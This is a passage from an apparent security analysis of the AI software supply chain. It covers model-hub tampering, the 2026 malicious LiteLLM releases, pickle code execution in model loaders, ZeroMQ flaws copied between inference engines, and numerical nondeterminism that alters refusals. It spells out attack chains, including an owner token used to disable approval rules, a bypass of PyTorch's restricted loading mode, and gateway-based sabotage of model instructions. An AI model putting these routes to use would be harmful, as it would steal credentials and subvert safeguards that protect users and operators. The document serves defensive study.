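The hub comes closer to meeting all four conditions when the failure is one of integrity, meaning that users don't receive the files they expect. Its reach is the same. Programs that had not pinned a commit would automatically download a malicious change to `main` when they restarted or first loaded the model. The altered weights would determine the model's answers, and in some formats the files could also run code on the user's machine. An earlier clean commit would usually be available as a substitute, but users would keep running the altered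 model until someone discovered the change.

An attacker who controls one account can do this only to that account's models. The July 2026 intruder may have been close to being able to do it across the hub. Users who pin commits and check hashes against their own records would be protected from changes to models they already use. But when they download a model for the first time, its hash usually comes from Hugging Face too, so an attacker who controlled the hub could alter both the model and the hash.

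## Malicious releases of widely used AI packages

An attacker can reach thousands of AI systems by publishing a malicious version of a package they already use. This takes less effort than the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, in which the intruder had to work through several internal systems. One stolen key may be enough to publish the malicious version, and installers then deliver it to everyone whose settings accept it. In 2026 this happened twice to LiteLLM, the gateway software that holds a company's keys to its model providers.

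Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that attackers hope someone will install by mistake. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) on the first LiteLLM attack treats malware inside an established package as a different kind of threat. Users already trust such a package, and many receive new versions automatically.

### How a bad release spreads

An attacker first needs to be able to publish the package, either with a maintainer's upload key or by controlling the project's build pipeline, the automated system that tests code changes and prepares releases. Build pipelines often hold their own keys. They also run other people's software, including tools that scan code for security flaws, so an attacker who alters a popular scanner can collect keys from many projects at once.

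The attacker then publishes a new version under the package's real name. Anyone whose allowed version range includes the new release can receive it at their next fresh installation, which often runs unattended on a build server. The malicious code searches the machine for passwords and keys and sends them to the attacker. Some of those keys may belong to maintainers of other packages, and the attacker can use them to publish more malicious releases. PyPI's engineers say the cycle continues as long as it brings in new credentials.

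### March 2026: from Trivy to LiteLLM

The first LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. A group known as TeamPCP had stolen a Trivy access token by exploiting a badly configured build process, according to the security company Akamai. About three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to replace the code behind nearly every version tag of the component that runs Trivy in build pipelines. Akamai counts 76 of 77 tags, while BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives 75 of 76.

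A version tag is a label on a commit, and anyone with sufficient rights can move it to another commit, much like the `main` branch on a model hub. Developers who specified an older Trivy version by its tag could therefore receive the attackers' code while believing they had pinned the scanner.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, and LiteLLM's maintainers believe the compromise started there (*Security Update*, 2026). PyPI's engineers also trace the compromise to an upload token exposed through Trivy. The attackers took five days to get from Trivy to LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs found that during that time the campaign also passed through npm, Aqua's internal code repositories and another security company, Checkmarx.

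On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed LiteLLM's build pipeline, so neither version had a matching release in the public source repository. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, so developers who used just the client library were not affected. The code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, which could happen during installation.

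A mistake in the LiteLLM malware led to its discovery. Each time the malware ran, it started another Python process that ran it again, until the machine had no memory left. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a developer named McMahon traced the crash to the LiteLLM package he had just installed and published his findings. PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined the releases.

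LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes and FutureSearch says 46, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably right, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. Its log puts the first user report 79 minutes after the upload, about half an hour after FutureSearch's timeline has the quarantine starting. LiteLLM also advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their machines, although the shorter estimates would mean the danger ended at about 11:20.

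People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the maintainers had pinned its dependencies and it did not use the compromised PyPI packages. Users who built their own images that day without pinning LiteLLM could get a compromised version.

Few of the packages that depend on LiteLLM offered similar protection. FutureSearch found 2,337 that depended on it directly, and 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. More than half of the 2,337 set only a minimum version. Another 383 set an upper limit that was too high to exclude the malicious releases.

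Three days later the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for phone services. PyPI automatically quarantined the malicious releases after trusted researchers reported them, but by then they had been available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The first report took 1 hour and 45 minutes to arrive, and automatic quarantine cannot shorten that part of the delay because it relies on someone noticing the problem first.

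### October 2026: a signed release from the real pipeline

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a master key exposed by mistake on 27 May. The key was in a configuration file in one of the project's public repositories and gave access to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an internal tool that ran AI agents to propose code changes. The team quickly noticed, removed the file from the repository's visible history and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

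The agents needed access to GitHub to propose changes, and someone had given them an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. An attacker used the token on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, and GitHub did not require a second factor. The attacker then had full control of every LiteLLM repository and used that control to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.

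The attacker next tried to make the release repository take LiteLLM's code from a malicious copy, but the repository's approval rules blocked the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the rules and made the change.

Publishing a release normally required an authorised engineer to start it and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office to approve it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

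At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. The team learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI froze the release at 13:23, but the container images stayed available until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to the container registry.

LiteLLM's official container was the safe choice in March, but it carried the malware in October. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that general labels such as `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to infected images, so users who followed them could receive one without choosing a version. Earlier versions and the private edition for enterprise customers were clean.

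As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. It collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI development tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database. It also installed a backdoor that let the attacker run more code, so replacing every stolen key might not end the attacker's access to the machine.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the security company Wiz, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals can run models on such accounts and leave the owners with the bill. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, but that group is only known to be linked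 to the March attack, and LiteLLM has not named the October attacker.

### Why the hardening after March did not prevent it

After the March incident, LiteLLM's maintainers built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and began signing their container images. They also worked on provenance attestations, which are signed statements of the source and build process that produced a file, as LiteLLM announced that spring. On PyPI they adopted Trusted Publishing, under which a named build process uploads each release with a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent upload key to steal. In *August Townhall Updates*, the company's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, announced 79 security fixes in a month and a new Director of Security.

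Most of the release changes addressed the March attack, in which someone with a stolen upload key bypassed the pipeline. FutureSearch had argued then that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the attack, because the attackers would also have had to take over the project's automated build process. In October the attacker did take over that process. The signature on 1.107.0 was genuine, but a signature only shows which process produced a file, not whether the code is harmless.

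The weak point was an agent tool outside the pipeline that held an owner's token with no restrictions. Wang calls the Agent Platform experimental, although Dholakia and Jaffer had presented it in *May Townhall Updates* as the company's biggest bet yet. An experimental tool can easily get less scrutiny than a release system, but this one held a credential that could override the release system.

The release probably would have happened even if the approval rule had not been relaxed. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule without help, and thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. The office device would therefore have forced the attacker to leave more of these entries. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route. Giving the agents a token that could only propose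 changes would have left the attacker with far less access even after the leak.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to compromise "multiple independent security controls". Wang's later account suggests that these controls were much less independent, because the owner's token could disable the repository's restrictions and also led the attacker to the two engineers' tokens.

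In November LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key, which an attacker could have stolen. The October attacker did not need to steal it, because the pipeline signed whatever it built.

### Three related incidents

An attacker can also get malware into an installation without access to the project's accounts. In the last week of December 2022, people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) on Linux could receive a malicious package called torchtriton. The real torchtriton was on PyTorch's own download site, but someone had registered the same name on PyPI, and pip installed that copy instead. The malicious package collected system information and private files, including login keys. Users of PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected, and PyPI recorded only a few thousand downloads of the package. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and put a harmless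 placeholder under the old name on PyPI, much as npm had done after left-pad.

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, is closer to both LiteLLM cases. PyPI published an analysis the following week. The attackers first used the project's own build pipeline to put malicious code into two releases, then published two more with an upload token that nobody had revoked. Their code mined cryptocurrency, which uses a lot of processor time and is hard to hide for long. LiteLLM's developers could have learned from the attack, nearly two years before October 2026, that a project's own pipeline can publish malware and that a forgotten upload token can still work after the first clean-up.

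In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in one campaign. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the client library for Mistral's models. The LiteLLM gateway connects to Mistral but was unaffected, because its developers had written their own connection instead of using the library. Installing fewer packages reduces the number of people who can compromise a gateway in this way.

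### How many installations a bad release reaches

A rough estimate of the number of installations exposed is

E = r × t × s

where r is the number of installations per hour, t is the number of hours the release is live, and s is the share of installations that take new releases automatically.

PyPI estimates that LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, so r is about 102,000 an hour. PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of installations were unpinned, but it calculated this figure by comparing downloads of the malicious releases with normal traffic. Using it in the formula for March would therefore only reproduce PyPI's original download count.

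The October attack is a fairer test. According to Cornelißen's times, the malicious code was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Installations per hour (r) | 102,000 | 102,000, assumed unchanged |
| Hours live on PyPI (t) | 2.53 | 1.73 |
| Expected installations of all versions (r × t) | 258,000 | 177,000 |
| Recorded downloads of the bad releases | 119,000 | 49,000 |
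| Implied share taking them (s) | 46% | 28% |

With March's share of 46%, the formula predicts about 81,000 downloads in October, two-thirds more than Wiz counted. More users may have pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, or total traffic may have fallen. PyPI and Wiz may also have counted differently. March's share is uncertain too, because FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46 minutes, which would imply a share of 60%.

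All these shares are well below the 88% of dependent packages that allowed the bad versions. That figure counts packages, not installations, and a developer can install an unpinned package safely with a lock file, which fixes the exact version of everything installed. FutureSearch's download records fit this, since people who got the bad versions mostly used pip, while those who got older versions more often used uv, an installer that makes lock files routine.

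Repeated automated downloads and internal caches distort these counts, as they do for models. Of the downloads FutureSearch counted, 14,532 were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only on machines that loaded the gateway component. For October, the PyPI count leaves out the container images, which stayed available for almost an hour longer.

*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The number of organisations is plausible, but the number of pipelines is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads unless many pipelines shared cached copies or the count includes pipelines that the stolen credentials could reach.

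The formula is still useful for estimating the effect of a delay. With shares between 28% and 46%, each additional hour adds roughly 29,000 to 47,000 downloads. A bad LiteLLM release that stayed on PyPI for 30 days would be downloaded 21 to 34 million times, and probably more, because some people who pin their packages would upgrade during the month. The harm can be done within seconds of installation, because going back to a clean version stops further theft but doesn't make the stolen keys safe again.

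### Quick theft and the patience of the xz attacker

The person or group behind "Jia Tan" spent more than two years doing useful work on xz-utils before adding the backdoor. TeamPCP moved from Trivy to LiteLLM in five days, and the October attacker published a release 11 days after first using the leaked key. Both had the credentials of people who were already trusted, so neither had to win a maintainer's trust.

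The xz attacker seems to have used invented people to gain control of the project, and TeamPCP seems to have used them to hinder warnings. In March 2026, automated accounts flooded the GitHub discussion where users were trying to warn one another about LiteLLM. FutureSearch cites an analysis by Rami McCarthy, who found that 76% of these accounts overlapped with a network that had earlier disrupted warnings about Trivy.

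Unlike the xz backdoor, which was built to wait until its owner chose to use it, the LiteLLM malware acted immediately on every machine where it ran. It sent data to an outside address, and a careful administrator could notice that traffic. The attackers apparently expected to be discovered and wanted to collect as many keys as possible first.

PyPI received the first report of the March release after 79 minutes, and LiteLLM's team knew about the October release after just under 80. The xz backdoor, by comparison, went undetected for nearly five weeks. The people who found the xz backdoor and the March malware were each investigating a machine that had become slow or unresponsive, and better-written malware might have lasted longer in both cases.

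The LiteLLM releases reached tens of thousands of installations, but the xz backdoor was still mostly in pre-release editions of Linux when it was found. Linux distributions test a new version for weeks or months before most users get it. PyPI delivers new versions immediately, so even a response within two hours came too late for many LiteLLM users.

### What about sabotage of a model's behaviour?

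None of these attackers is known to have changed a model's output. They took keys or computing time, which they could sell or use immediately. Making a bank's chatbot give bad advice, by contrast, would benefit only someone with a particular interest in that bank.

Every request and answer passes through a gateway, so the attackers could also have used malicious code there to rewrite the instructions a company gives its model, or to send requests to a different model from the one the company tested. The October attacker could have added such code to an infected gateway later, through the backdoor in 1.107.0. Any stolen model-hub tokens could also have let attackers alter model weights.

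The lack of known sabotage cases is weak evidence that sabotage is rare, because theft is much easier to detect. Malware that steals keys has to send them somewhere, and the keys turn up when someone uses them. Sabotage that makes a model's answers slightly worse leaves neither of these signs, and users will probably blame the model itself.

An ordinary LiteLLM bug from July 2026 gives some idea of what people notice. Anthropic's models can reuse work from a prompt's repeated opening, which makes requests cheaper. LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 moved some instructions in requests that the coding tool Claude Code sent through Amazon's cloud, so the openings often no longer matched. The answers were still correct and no request failed, but for the customers who reported the problem, reuse fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled.

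The bug lasted six days, and the only symptoms LiteLLM reported were missed reuse and a higher bill. A change that slightly altered the answers without raising the bill could well have lasted longer, especially if its author had tried to hide it, but one bug isn't enough to estimate how much longer.

A saboteur would need to be as patient as the xz attacker and compromise a package as widely used as LiteLLM. The 2026 attackers had access to that many users for about two hours each time, which was long enough to steal keys but left little time to influence decisions that people make with a model over months. The xz attacker's approach would suit sabotage better because a trusted maintainer could introduce a small change that looked like an ordinary mistake.

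## Shared flaws in model loaders and inference engines

LiteLLM's attackers had to get their own code into a package. An attacker can skip that step if software that AI teams already run has an exploitable flaw. Two likely places for one are the inference engine and the model loader, the code that opens a model's files. A flaw in either can let an outsider run code on every machine that uses it.

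### How opening a model can run code

Python programs often save objects in the pickle format. A pickle file contains data and instructions for rebuilding the object, such as "create a list" or "call this function with these values", which Python carries out as it loads the file. An instruction can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands, so a malicious file can take over before the program uses any of the model's weights. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, strongly discourages using pickle at all.

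PyTorch has long used pickle to save models, often in files ending in `.bin` or `.pt`. This was reasonable when researchers mostly shared files with trusted colleagues, but anyone can upload a file to a model hub.

Some models also come with their own code. Transformers includes code for the common model designs, but the developer of a new design can put Python files next to the weights on the hub. If a user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads those files and runs them. No package registry lists these files as a dependency, and unless the user specifies a commit, the model's owner can change the code that runs at any time.

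Configuration files can be unsafe even though they mostly hold settings, such as the number of layers. Some name the code to load, or contain templates that can run code when a program fills them in. The intruder who got into Hugging Face in July 2026 used such a template in a dataset's configuration. Shifat and colleagues describe a similar flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to other language-processing tools.

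### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle for storing weights. A safetensors file starts with the name, number format, shape and position of each array, followed by the raw numbers. It contains no instructions to carry out, so opening it can't call a function. Most models now use safetensors, according to Corgea's *vllm*, a copy of a security notice from the developers of the inference engine vLLM.

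Safetensors protects only the step of reading the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the main risks in a packaged model as tampered weights, malicious adapters, unsafe model code, altered tokenizers and vulnerable dependencies. Safetensors stops a weights or adapter file from running code, but it does nothing about code stored beside the weights. It also doesn't detect tampered weights, so a model with a backdoor works just as well in safetensors as in pickle. An altered tokenizer could change the model's input without running any code.

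### The study of 16,977 flagged models

A hub can warn people about a dangerous file, but the warning helps only if it reaches whoever loads the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines what developers do with models that a scanner has already flagged. The study used a database from Protect AI, a security company that scans models on Hugging Face. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models with at least one of three problems: code that could run when the model loads, a hidden change to the model's design that alters its output when a trigger appears, or an unsafe operation that runs during use.

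The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of these models. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces on Hugging Face and had 419 derivatives.

One widely used sentiment classifier has more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Only four of its 24 derivatives had moved to safetensors. The others kept the older file format, and several triggered warnings about pickle.

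A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The most referenced flagged model, with 976 references, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Another is YOLO11, an official model from the computer-vision company Ultralytics, with 100 direct derivatives. Neither company is likely to be attacking its users. A harmless pickle file can set off a scanner by calling an unusual function, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that automatic labels may be unreliable. Scanners also miss real attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues cite other work in which disguised pickle files got past them.

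Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories to see how developers load these models. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same marker and converted each file into a graph of how values move through the program. An algorithm then found 809 recurring patterns around the marker, of which 195 remained after the researchers removed any that were part of a larger one.

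In the simplest patterns, the developer passes the model's name straight to a loading function. In others, the developer first stores the name in a variable or passes it through a custom function. Some programs load the model only under certain conditions, but these concern practical matters, such as whether a copy is already cached. None of the patterns included a check of the model's source or hash.

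I think this result is weaker than it sounds. The algorithm keeps only common patterns, so it would miss a few careful developers. The study also removed every fixed value from the graphs except the model's name and true-or-false settings. Developers who pin a model usually write the commit identifier as a fixed value, so pinned and unpinned code could have looked the same. The study does show that developers rarely write a separate verification step.

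The researchers then checked whether the code could trigger the problem the scanner had reported. For models flagged because they could run code on loading, the researchers found 533 places where the code apparently could trigger the problem. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these, and the developer had omitted or disabled the safeguard in the other 261. Separately, 48 places allowed custom model code from the hub.

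Some of the 261 are probably safe. Since version 2.6.0, PyTorch's loading function has used a restricted mode unless the developer turns it off, so omitting the setting is a problem mainly on older versions. The researchers read the code without running it and could not see which version each project had installed.

Programs built on Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics, Diffusers and several other frameworks often ended up calling the same Hugging Face download function. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this function should warn users before it fetches a flagged model, which would help people across many frameworks. A fault in the function could affect the same people. The attackers who compromised the Ultralytics package in December 2024 put their cryptocurrency miner in the files that download and load models.

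### A safeguard with its own flaw

PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, still reads pickle files but is supposed to accept only the instructions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and a few other approved objects. vLLM had been opening downloaded models without this restriction, a serious flaw that let a malicious model run code on the server. In January 2025 vLLM's developers fixed the flaw by turning the restricted mode on. MITRE's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025), an entry in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists version 0.7.0 as the repaired release.

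On 18 April 2025, GCVE's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) disclosed that a malicious file could also run code in the restricted mode, which PyTorch's documentation had treated as safe. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it, according to *CVE-2025-32434* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

vLLM's repair therefore didn't work on servers with an older PyTorch, as GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) pointed out five days later. An administrator could have read the January notice, upgraded vLLM the same day and still been vulnerable in April. Every other program that relied on the restricted mode had the same gap, however carefully its developers had written their own code.

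A second flaw in the restricted mode became public on 27 January 2026. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code, and PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable, including version 2.6.0, which had fixed the first flaw.

Updating a library can also introduce a flaw in software that depends on it. PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off a check on sparse arrays by default. These arrays save space by storing only nonzero entries. vLLM accepted arrays in users' requests without checking them thoroughly itself, so a badly formed array could crash the server and perhaps let the sender run code on it, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) explains.

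A shared default can also protect users when a developer makes a mistake. In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-69w3-r845-3855* (2026) described a part of Transformers that opened saved training files without turning on PyTorch's restricted loading mode. The flaw mattered only with PyTorch versions below 2.6, because later versions apply the restriction by default.

### How a flaw spreads by copying

PyTorch's flaws reached vLLM through an ordinary dependency, which researchers can find in a package graph. Developers can also spread a flaw by copying code between projects, as happened with the code that inference engines use for internal messages.

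A large model often runs as several programs, sometimes on several machines, that exchange messages. Many engines send these messages through a library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function that receives a pickled object and immediately unpickles it. This is safe if only the engine's own programs can send messages, but anyone else who can reach the connection may be able to run code on the server.

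The security company Oligo noticed this problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve. It published the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's code draws on both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, but the copying it documents starts with vLLM. Its account therefore does not support The Hacker News (2025), which calls Meta's flaw the root cause. Some of the other developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

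A dependency graph doesn't record that a file was copied from another project. When vLLM's developers fix their version, SGLang's copy stays unchanged, and no tool alerts SGLang's users that the notice about vLLM also applies to them. The graph would show that engines use the ZeroMQ library, but upgrading the library wouldn't help because the function was working as designed.

| Engine | Response to the flaw |
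|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, in October 2024 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Added a check on who sent each message, in version 0.18.2, by May 2025 |
| vLLM | Made a new, unaffected engine the default and left the old one unrepaired |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle in June 2025, with version 25.6.0 listed as fixed |
| SGLang | Had made only incomplete fixes by November 2025 |
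| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | Had not repaired it by November 2025 |

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) appeared on 29 April, six months after Meta's fix, and the notice about vLLM followed on 6 May. Meta's fix therefore did not lead to a general clean-up. The dates can't show which developer responded fastest, because Oligo doesn't say when it contacted each one.

Oligo counts vLLM among the engines that fixed the flaw, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) reports that the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine because the change would have been invasive. That engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and the flaw affected only deployments that split a model across several machines. The maintainers told anyone still using it this way to keep it on a secure network. Their decision seems reasonable, but a company that had turned the old engine back on would have been wrong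 to think that upgrading vLLM had fixed the flaw.

Other conditions limited the danger. Max Server was vulnerable only if the user had turned on an experimental feature, according to OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025). For TensorRT-LLM, GCVE (2025) describes an attacker who already has local access to the server, although Oligo cites a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for the flaw.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of them clearly on inference servers in commercial use. Some operators, then, hadn't restricted access to their internal messages. ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, so the total isn't a count of vulnerable engines.

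### More flaws of the same kind in 2026

Unsafe pickle code was a recurring problem in SGLang. In March 2026 CERT/CC disclosed two more flaws that allowed an outsider to run code on the server. They were in the code that generates images and other media and the code that divides work on a request between machines. In both cases, SGLang unpickled messages without checking who sent them. A researcher at Orca Security found the flaws during an audit, and SGLang 0.5.10 fixed them.

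Two months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described three more flaws in SGLang's media-generation component. The first was another unsafe use of pickle, on a connection that by default accepted messages from any network the machine was on. The second let an outsider write files to the server, and the third could let an outsider run code if the operator had turned on an optional feature. CERT/CC notified the project on 2 April. By 18 May it had received neither a reply nor a patch, so it published the flaws with advice to restrict network access.

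NVIDIA also had to repair TensorRT-LLM more than once. Corgea describes two later flaws that came from loading untrusted objects. One of the fixes removed pickle from code that passes weights between programs during training. A large engine may load pickled data in many places, so repairing the one that a security company reports can leave others unfixed.

Unsafe handling of saved objects is one of several common flaws in AI software. It was involved in 22 of the 295 language-model advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected. One common type of command injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a system command, was involved in the same number. The researchers found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language models. Web developers had known for years that opening untrusted pickle data was dangerous, and AI developers repeated the mistake in software that often runs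 on expensive machines with access to private conversations.

### How few engines matter

The number of engines that serve most open-weight models is hard to establish because engines run on private servers and operators don't have to disclose which one they use. Download counts are no better a measure of usage for engines than for packages and models.

Oligo reports that SGLang's GitHub page lists xAI, LinkedIn, Cursor, NVIDIA and the main American cloud providers among its adopters. This shows that large companies use the engine, but not how much of their traffic it handles. A listed organisation may use vLLM for most of its models, or run SGLang without the vulnerable features. I wouldn't estimate any engine's percentage share from evidence like this.

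Even accurate market share figures would understate concentration if they treated each engine as independent. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models on personal computers, were both built around llama.cpp, so a flaw in llama.cpp could affect users of all three. vLLM and SGLang compete, but some code has been copied between them. The share of deployments that contain a particular piece of code, across all products, would be more useful for assessing a security flaw.

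Copying also makes it harder to find a safe substitute. A company that moved from vLLM to SGLang in May 2025 to escape the messaging flaw would still have had the flaw. Moving to llama.cpp would have avoided it, because llama.cpp is written mainly in C++ and its model files don't contain pickled Python objects. But C++ programs are prone to memory errors, and the company would have had to check that its models still gave good answers on the new engine. Blocking outside access to the existing engine's internal connections would have been much quicker than switching.

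## How a library can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights

Moving a model from vLLM to llama.cpp can change its answers even if every weight stays the same. The weights determine most of what a model writes, but software prepares the input, does the arithmetic and picks each token. A fault in this software can change the answers without producing an error message.

### From a question to the next token

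When a customer types a question into a chatbot, the inference engine first arranges it in the model's fixed layout, called the chat template. The template determines where the company's instructions go and can add further instructions.

After the tokenizer runs, the engine looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through the model's layers, which mostly multiply them by the weights and add up the results. The result depends slightly on the numerical precision (how many digits the computer keeps) and on the kernels, the small programs that run each operation on a graphics processor. To save time, the engine usually processes several users' requests together as a batch.

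Running the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling code converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, which the engine adds to the text before repeating the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At 0, the code always picks the token with the highest score, while at 1 it picks each token with the probability calculated from the model's original scores.

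Agno, a library for building AI agents, used to ignore a temperature of 0 for Claude models. Its code checked whether the developer had set a temperature but treated 0 as unset, so Claude ran at its default of about 1. Developers who asked for the most predictable answers got more random ones, without any warning. Agno's *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output* describes the fix.

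### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do this arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that keeps three digits would add 1,000, 4 and 4 to get either 1,000 or 1,010, depending only on the order, although the exact sum is 1,008. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

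A model computes each token's score by adding many thousands of numbers, which introduces small rounding errors. These rarely matter, because one token usually scores well above the rest. But if the two best tokens score 14.31 and 14.30, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order. The answer then continues with a different token, and the rest of it can change too, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

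Differences early in a reply may matter most for safety. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could significantly change a model's responses. It also found that small rounding differences early on could change the long chain of thought a reasoning model writes before answering.

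### A thousand answers at temperature zero

At temperature 0, a model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines tested this by giving a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the answers diverged from there.

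The main cause of the varying answers was the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes at once. Batches grow when the server is busy, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using it. Many kernels divide up their sums differently for large and small batches so that no part of the processor sits idle, and this changes the order of addition. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which can finish their work in a different order each time, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result never changed.

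Thinking Machines wrote replacement kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the new kernels were slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the replacements and 42 seconds with an improved version. The improved version took 62% longer than the normal kernels, although the company had not put much effort into making it fast. The replacements make answers repeatable only on one setup, so a different GPU or PyTorch version can still produce different answers.

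The same problem can affect a model during training. In reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates answers and a separate training program uses them to adjust the weights. The two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same answer. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch or eliminated it.

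Most of these differences are harmless, like the two versions of Feynman's birthplace. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching also changes refusals by comparing answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. The first experiment covered 31,410 scored answers from three small models. Under automated scoring, 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of results on ordinary ability questions changed. A reviewer then read 63 of the changed answers and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%.

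A larger experiment with 15 models found rates between 0.00% and 2.39%, again with automated scoring. More answers changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases from the first experiment. Of these, 22 changed again with vLLM's standard kernels, but none did with kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. Batching therefore seems to have a real but small effect on refusals, at least in models of this size.

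### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, McAllister, 2025).

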